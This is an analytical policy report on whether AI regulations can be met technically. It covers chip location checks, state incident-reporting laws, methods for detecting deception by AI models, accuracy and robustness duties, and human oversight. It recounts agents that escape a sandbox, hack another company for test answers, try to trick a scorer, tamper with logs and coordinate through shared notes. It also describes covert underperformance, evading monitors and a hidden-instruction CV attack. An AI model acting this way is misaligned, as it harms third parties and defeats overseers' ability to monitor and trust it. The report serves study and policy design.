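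This is good evidence that location checks are feasible for cooperative customers. But the number of chips covered doesn't measure accuracy, and Nvidia's announcement gave no figures for missed diversions or false alarms. Detecting a smuggler is also much harder than checking the location of a customer who wants to pass an audit.

Measurements of other ways to monitor chips are limited too. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training among other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to hide what they were doing. If one job in a hundred were AI training and the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds of job, only 16% of the jobs it flagged would be AI training. Ansari found no published study of false positives for detection from power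 consumption alone.

The Chip Security Act's verification requirement has changed between versions. In August 2025, a version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 instead required "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) kept the requirement for reliable verification but tied it to recommendations that the Commerce Department would make after studying the options.

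Under that text, security mechanisms include periodic on-site audits and attestations by certain trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for. The department could therefore let an exporter comply without any chip reporting its location. Companies can already do either, but whether an audit or attestation amounts to "reliable verification" depends on how often diverted chips escape notice, and the text sets no limit on that. The final wording may differ. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

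Huizenga's text also allows for false alarms. The department may require firms to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it must first allow them reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, so a failed check could lead to further inquiry without disabling a data centre.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 chips have been diverted and the location check has the same error rates as the detector in the first example. It would flag 99 chips that had been diverted and 999 that had not, so about one flag in eleven would be right. An inspector could find out which flags were right by checking serial numbers on site, and one visit could cover all the flagged chips in a data centre.

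## Detecting deception by AI models

Some laws depend on developers noticing when a model itself misbehaves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and all three define the term identically. Three of the four categories require harm that has already happened: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that amendments had narrowed certain categories to incidents that cause harm. The fourth category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer, and because it requires no harm, it is the only one that can give the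 state advance warning.

An incident falls in the deception category if a model uses deception to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

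The laws differ on when the developer must report. The table is based on the committee's analysis, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| State | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
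| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

### Deception, error and gaming a score

The laws do not define deception. Researchers generally use the term "strategic deception" for a model systematically creating false beliefs in people because doing so helps it reach some goal. Under this definition, a false statement counts as deception only if the model had information that contradicted it and the falsehood served a purpose.

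Suppose a coding agent reports that a program has passed all its tests, and an engineer later finds that the program doesn't work. The agent may have misread the test results, which is an error. It may have made up the result without running the tests, only because such reports usually include one, which is often called hallucination. It may have deleted the tests that failed, without hiding the deletion, because its training rewarded a clean result. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming a score. It is a clear case of strategic deception only if the agent also disguised the deletion so that the engineer would approve the work.

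In real cases, gaming a task can overlap with deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to update a web app. Instead of finishing the update, it took a screenshot of a fake version, which was likely to mislead anyone who looked at it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from attacking computers, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out through previously unknown software flaws. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026)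 described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a model working as agents began leaving one another notes in a shared system in May, although they were supposed to work alone. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the notes or understand their significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to the agents, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible.

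OpenAI named gaming the score as a primary cause of the breach. The 198 tasks that none of its models had solved before made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, also investigated. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

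### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's law was in force at the time. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the shared definition within days of OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the definition arguably did not require a report. No one had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply.

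They were undecided about whether the models had been deceptive. The models had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they might only have been using every means available. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The attempts to tamper with logs, which became public only in late August, make it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive.

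The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the sandbox. But the definition requires deception to be the means of subversion, a difficulty that Arnold and Llerena do not discuss separately. The agents escaped by exploiting faulty software, which does not deceive anyone. Their clearest attempt at deception targeted the scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is not part of "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that falsifying logs interferes with monitoring whatever the motive.

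Commentators disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena reply that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which a hacking test does not test for.

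Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It did show that models could attack a company without human direction, and the definition of catastrophic risk mentions both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". But as Arnold and Llerena point out, almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do, and the laws don't specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with.

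California's officials agreed that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

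### A conclusion before the investigation

Snow gave his view of the breach more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs. Arnold and Llerena had identified this problem in July. An incident is reportable only if it involved deception and demonstrated an increased risk, but establishing either often takes a detailed investigation. A report is meant to prompt that investigation and give the state its results. The law therefore requires a finding before the investigation that could produce it, and the report must state why the incident qualifies.

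New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief and letting a developer amend its report as it learns more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* keeps the "reasonable belief" wording in its summary of the enacted Illinois law. But the belief still has to cover all four elements. An engineer who finds that a model has left its sandbox has good evidence of a security failure but may have none of deception or the risk of mass death.

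A legislator could avoid the circularity by choosing a trigger that engineers can observe. Arnold and Llerena would still require reports of deception, but they suggest also covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure. A rule about unauthorised internet access would have required OpenAI to report what its team saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Such a rule would produce many reports of minor events. Arnold and Llerena want reports to be more detailed than current laws require, but they would limit the burden by letting developers file many of them periodically. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, developers could send a simple notice first and the details later.

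### Testing behaviour

If the law keeps its deception category, developers need a way to recognise deception. The most direct method is to put a model in a situation where it could gain from deceiving someone and see what it does. Researchers first ask a question when the model has nothing to gain from a false answer, to check that it can answer correctly. They then ask the same question when a false answer would help the model complete its task. If the model consistently answers correctly in the first case and incorrectly in the second over many trials, the false answers are unlikely to come from error or invention.

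*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting relevant information. OpenAI ran the study jointly with Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of trials. After the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

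That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The ability of a model to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured it by giving models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

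Even a moderate ability to recognise tests can make a model seem much less deceptive than it is. Suppose a model deceives in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will observe deception in 1% of trials, a fifth of the true rate. If it recognises 98%, they will observe deception in 0.1% of trials, and there is an 82% chance that they will see none in 200 trials.

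The laws make deception by AI models harder for the state to detect. A developer is most likely to find deception in a test designed to elicit it, and the definition of a reportable case excludes those tests. The exclusion is sensible, since a careful laboratory would otherwise have to report its own experiments. But it limits reportable cases to those that arise in ordinary use or in tests of something else, where nobody has set up the situation to make deception easy to recognise.

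### Reading the reasoning

Outside such tests, a developer can use software or a second model to read the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. This reasoning can reveal a purpose that the final answer does not. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. What the agents wrote is better evidence of what they were doing than any record of their network traffic.

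OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the breach. It later concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the breach, knowing what kind of behaviour they needed to catch. The company's summary also gives no false positive rate. If the rate was high, the security team might not have had time to read the alerts.

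The agents in the breach were attempting very difficult tasks, on which models struggle to hide their intentions. Easier tasks give a monitor less to read, and the experiments with hints showed that a transcript with no sign of deception does little to prove that a model was honest. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's monitors mostly failed to catch a model that did worse work without disclosing it.

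### Probing internal activity

A probe looks for deception in a model's internal computations instead of its text. As a model processes each token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b.

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high on examples labelled deceptive and low on those labelled honest. They then average the score over a whole reply and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold.

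*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The researchers trained probes on simple examples, such as replies the model gave when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged it inadequate as a robust defence.

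If deceptive replies were as rare as harmful users, most flags for deception would be wrong. A probe also measures resemblance to its training examples, so it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies deception in them, such as an instruction to play a role.

Clear examples of deception by AI models are scarce. To label a reply as deceptive, researchers have to show that the model had the correct information and that the falsehood served a goal. They can be fairly sure of both when they order a model to lie, but the model is then following instructions, and its internal activity may be quite different from when it deceives its developer. When nobody ordered the lie, the label depends on a disputed judgement about the model's purpose. For example, the Hugging Face breach left a record of about 1,200 agents, but specialists can still disagree about which of them were deceiving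 OpenAI and which were gaming a score. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they would need to tell whether a detector works.

A probe can flag a deceptive reply that looks innocent, and a monitor can reveal a motive that a probe cannot. A developer will catch more deception by combining both with behavioural tests than by using any one of the three. But no combination has been shown to reliably detect strategic deception in frontier models outside a test.

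### Reporting only what one finds

A defender of the laws could reply that developers can comply without being able to detect deception, because they only have to report what they already know. California's duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that misses one has not breached it. New York and Illinois require a report once the developer has learned certain facts, but don't require it to look for them.

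The reply describes the reporting duty correctly, but the duty gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One pays for monitoring, finds six and reports them, while the other monitors nothing and reports none. The second has spent less, and an official who compared the two records would think its models were safer. Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this incentive in risk assessments: if an assessment can trigger a duty to report but the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

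Other parts of the laws, however, make it riskier for a large developer to deliberately avoid looking for deception. The developer must write and follow a safety framework that covers how it identifies critical incidents and manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and California protects employees who raise certain concerns. But a developer can faithfully follow a weak framework, and employees can't report something no one has recorded.

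There is no evidence that OpenAI avoided looking. It monitored much of its other work and brought in outside investigators, although Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. The breach exposes an ambiguity in the word "discovering". If a junior team sees a model on the internet in May and the people responsible for incidents understand what happened only in July, the law does not make clear when the developer discovered it. The state also cannot infer much from a lack of reports. "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, at the August hearing.

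A legislator could remove much of the incentive by requiring a minimum amount of monitoring, a process duty that developers can already meet. Since the breach, OpenAI has required its monitors to read the reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A law could require the same of every large developer without requiring the monitors to catch every deception.

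## Guaranteeing what a system will output

Monitoring shows what a model has done, but several laws concern what it will do next. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to resist attack. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and privacy campaigners argue that this covers false claims chatbots make about people. China regulates what chatbots may generate. Since December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

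### Accuracy and resistance to attack

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The wording on attackers is firmer. Systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance, though the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

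The easiest duty to meet is to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. The maker of a tool that sorts job applications can compare its choices with those of experienced recruiters and print the result. This is harder for a system that writes text, because its possible outputs are unlimited. Paul and Nandy derive their pass mark for robustness from the provider's own documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art, and record the justification with the test result. An official can then challenge the pass mark, but another provider could justify a different one.

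Resistance to attack is a bigger problem. An applicant might add a line of white text to a CV telling the software to rank it first, which a language model would read but a recruiter wouldn't see. Marino wrote in 2024 that nobody could block attacks that use specially designed inputs. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences.

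Developers have nevertheless made attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But while its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, they needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This is progress towards an "appropriate" level of resistance, though it falls well short of a guarantee.

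*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in these provisions too. The Digital Omnibus amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since given some providers another way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system counts as meeting them if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

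### What a clean test proves

Testing an AI system checks only a sample of its outputs. If a provider runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%, so a service with ten million uses a day could pass them all and still fail 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To reduce the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

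Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the provider tests only in English, but 1% of the system's 10 million daily uses are in Danish and a tenth of those fail. The tests could not reveal any of these 10,000 daily failures. The tests must also be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions may provide little more evidence than the original 30.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a failure. If one rewording in 1,000 defeats a safeguard, an ordinary user will rarely find one, but a program that tries 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

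Finally, the system must behave in use as it did in the tests. A provider that changes the documents a chatbot draws on is no longer running the system it tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness). Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises this objection to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that developers design AI agents to obey the law. She argues that no robust method can guarantee lawful behaviour in advance, and warns of "performative compliance" by agents that obey only while someone is checking.

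O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a clearer target than human values. Hernandez Delgado replies that an agent trained on the letter of the law may exploit loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must work out what each rule is for, which brings back the problem of specifying values. Better drafting would help with loopholes, but tests still wouldn't reliably show how an agent behaves elsewhere.

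### What mathematics can prove

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a defined range. Take a lender's model that awards three points for each year of credit history, deducts two for each €1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant with six years of history and €2,000 of debt scores 14. If her history could be wrong by up to half a year and her debt by up to €500, her lowest possible score is

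14 − (3 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.5) = 11.5.

No error within those limits can change the decision. One calculation covers infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do.

A neural network chains many such sums together. In a common design, each unit passes on its sum if positive and zero otherwise. A verifier calculates the range of values each unit can take and carries the ranges forward, layer by layer. The ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, because the verifier allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even if no real input could cause that. The verifier can narrow the ranges by treating each unit's positive and zero cases separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, although good tools rule out most of them without checking each one.

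In 2017 Katz and colleagues used this approach to prove properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 such units. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, typically proving that tiny changes to a particular picture's pixels can't change its label. Such a proof is useful evidence of robustness under Article 15, but it does not show that the label was right.

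Leading language models are hard to verify partly because they are so large and partly because a verifier needs a mathematical definition of the property it must prove. "The score stays above 10" is such a definition, but "the answer is true" is not, because whether an answer is true depends on facts outside the model.

A developer can still guarantee some things about the output of a language model of any size by restricting it from outside. Before each token is chosen, software can exclude every token that doesn't fit a fixed format. A hiring tool restricted like this can output only "interview", "reject" or "refer to a person", however cleverly an applicant words the CV, though it may still reject the wrong people. A payment system can block any transfer above €1,000, whatever an AI agent requests. A guarantee is much more realistic where legislators can express the danger as a limit on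 actions than where the duty concerns judgement or truth.

### False statements about people

A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself. Its reply falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model "to eliminate inaccurate results".

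noyb had filed an earlier complaint in Austria in April 2024 about a wrong date of birth. The person concerned was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who told Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed "public figure" in the complaint. OpenAI answered that it could block data in response to certain prompts but could not correct them.

A model does not store a birthday as a record that someone can correct, and it can easily produce a plausible wrong date. Kalai and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in September 2025, linked such errors to how often a fact appears in the training data. They expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of birthdays appear in that data only once. They also blamed tests that give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

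A model can reduce its errors by declining to answer. On one set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while giving almost as many correct answers. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but any model has the same trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer false statements.

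Searching the web also helps a model avoid false statements. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the Holmen complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT from before it added online search. noyb agreed that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but objected that the false information might remain inside the system. This objection is weaker when the model invented the story than when it copied it, because an invented story may never have been stored in the model.

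Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR covers every such invention. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks strong on that test, because the answer used his full name and mixed real details with false ones. If the GDPR applies, its accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, but it does not require a guarantee that no error will occur.

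European authorities have given little guidance on which steps are reasonable. In May 2024 a task force of national regulators found that OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*). The task force did not set an acceptable error rate.

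The individual complaints have moved slowly. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees OpenAI because the company has its main EU establishment there, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending late that year. The Holmen complaint also went to Ireland. In November 2026, noyb still listed it as pending, and the latest entry was from June 2025.

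Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI did not settle the question either. It was the only final decision any European authority had made about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations.

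Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled a related complaint from a Dutch user who wanted a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used for training. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that it had no index of its training data by person. OpenAI said it could search for an exact identifier, such as the user's email address, which it did not find, but could not locate every passage about the user. It promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training. The user had called an earlier reply unsatisfactory but did not respond to the regulator's final inquiry, and the regulator treated the matter as resolved.

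*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission's report on five years of supervising AI, has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object and several other issues, but none for accuracy. The regulator could still make a workable order in the Holmen case, because OpenAI can block a particular falsehood and repeatedly test whether it returns. But an order to eliminate all inaccurate statements about people would require an ability that no developer has.

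### How China turned a guarantee into a quota

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI that required generated content to be true and accurate. Providers also had to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a model produced prohibited content, they had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again.

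The final measures, which the regulator and six other agencies issued in July 2023, replaced the duty to generate true content with a duty to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable, taking into account the type of service. They softened the duty on training data in the same way. They also dropped the three-month deadline and required providers to act promptly, for example by retraining the model, and to report the problem.

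The final text still banned certain content, including incitement to subvert the state. The draft had prohibited false information in general, but the final version referred to information that is false and harmful.

Neither version contained any numbers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published them in February 2024 in TC260-003, which tells providers how to assess a service before registering it with the authorities.

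| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

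A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such questions would then be about 12%, compared with 0.3% if it had no failures. The questions are meant to expose risks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the service fails in everyday use.

A provider can't make its service look safe by having it refuse every request, because a chatbot that did so would pass one of the two refusal tests but fail the other.

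Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and they apply to sensitive services such as medical information. Most of the others concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of people's rights. Under the document's general provision on accuracy, providers should take technical measures to reduce errors. A duty that originally covered every statement is now partly a quota and partly this instruction.

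The change made compliance possible and gave officials something to check. A provider can pass even if it knows its system still makes some errors, but it must still act when it discovers illegal content. A national standard that builds on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

### The ban on nudification apps

In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok became able to edit pictures, and people used it to flood the social network X with sexualised fakes of women and girls, according to Tech Policy Press. The EU responded by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

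A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

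The provider of an app designed to undress people can comply by withdrawing it, so there is no feasibility gap. A general image generator needs a filter, but this task is easier than checking whether a statement is true. Nudity is visible in the image, so software can inspect each picture before the user receives it. The picture does not show whether the person in it consented, but a cautious provider can avoid that question by refusing to generate any realistic nudity, although this also blocks some lawful pictures.

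A filter will still miss some images, and a persistent user can keep trying. If the filter catches 99% of prohibited pictures, its misses are independent, and the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, a user has only about a 5% chance of getting a picture through before the account closes. The user can then open another account, so the law's additional requirement that safeguards "correct observed or reported misuse" matters as much as the quality of the filter.

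The preamble to the European Union regulation softens the requirement to "reliably prevent" prohibited output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider can produce evidence of this through testing, including deliberate attempts to get around the filter. The word "reproducible" also means that one freak image would not put a provider in breach.

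Providers of open-weight models can't rely on a filter, since users can remove it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for misuse by third parties or for jailbreaks. The final text gives them only part of that protection. Providers must anticipate foreseeable ways to bypass their safeguards without significant technical modification, and must respond to misuse they learn about. What counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how they released the model. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

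Enforcement is now the more obvious weakness. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Together, the ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that officials have asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

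## Keeping humans able to oversee and stop a system

Even if nobody can guarantee what a system will output, a law can require that a person be able to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. But effective oversight also depends on the person watching the system, whom the provider does not control.

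### The five abilities in Article 14

The provider must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these require abilities that the system lacks, and others require abilities that the overseer lacks.

| Ability | What the provider can supply | What may still be missing | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Test results and known weaknesses | Knowledge of failures that no test has revealed | Mostly the machine |
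| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output | A warning and some training | The power to resist the tendency | The person |
| Interpret the output correctly | Instructions and explanation tools | Faithful explanations, and the skill to read them | Both |
| Disregard or override the output | An override button | Knowing when to press it, and freedom to do so | The person and the employer |
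| Stop the system in a safe state | A stop button | A safe state to stop in, if the system runs machinery | The machine and its surroundings |

The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not say that they must overcome it. A provider could plausibly comply by including a paragraph about it in the manual.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes, as two people comparing the same pair of similar faces probably will. EU or national law can also waive the second check for police and border authorities, whose false matches can lead to innocent people being detained.

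### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Governments relied on human oversight long before the AI Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies that required it. They all assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the research collected in the paper suggested that people mostly do it badly.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested, in effect, whether awareness is enough. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI advice, one had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a model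 that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed the advice as often as the group with the fair model did.

The participants may have been paying attention. The experiment paid them more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model was somewhat more accurate than the fair one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The warning failed whether or not they were paying attention. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that, in another study, people advised by a race-biased hiring system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, although without advice they chose from each group equally often.

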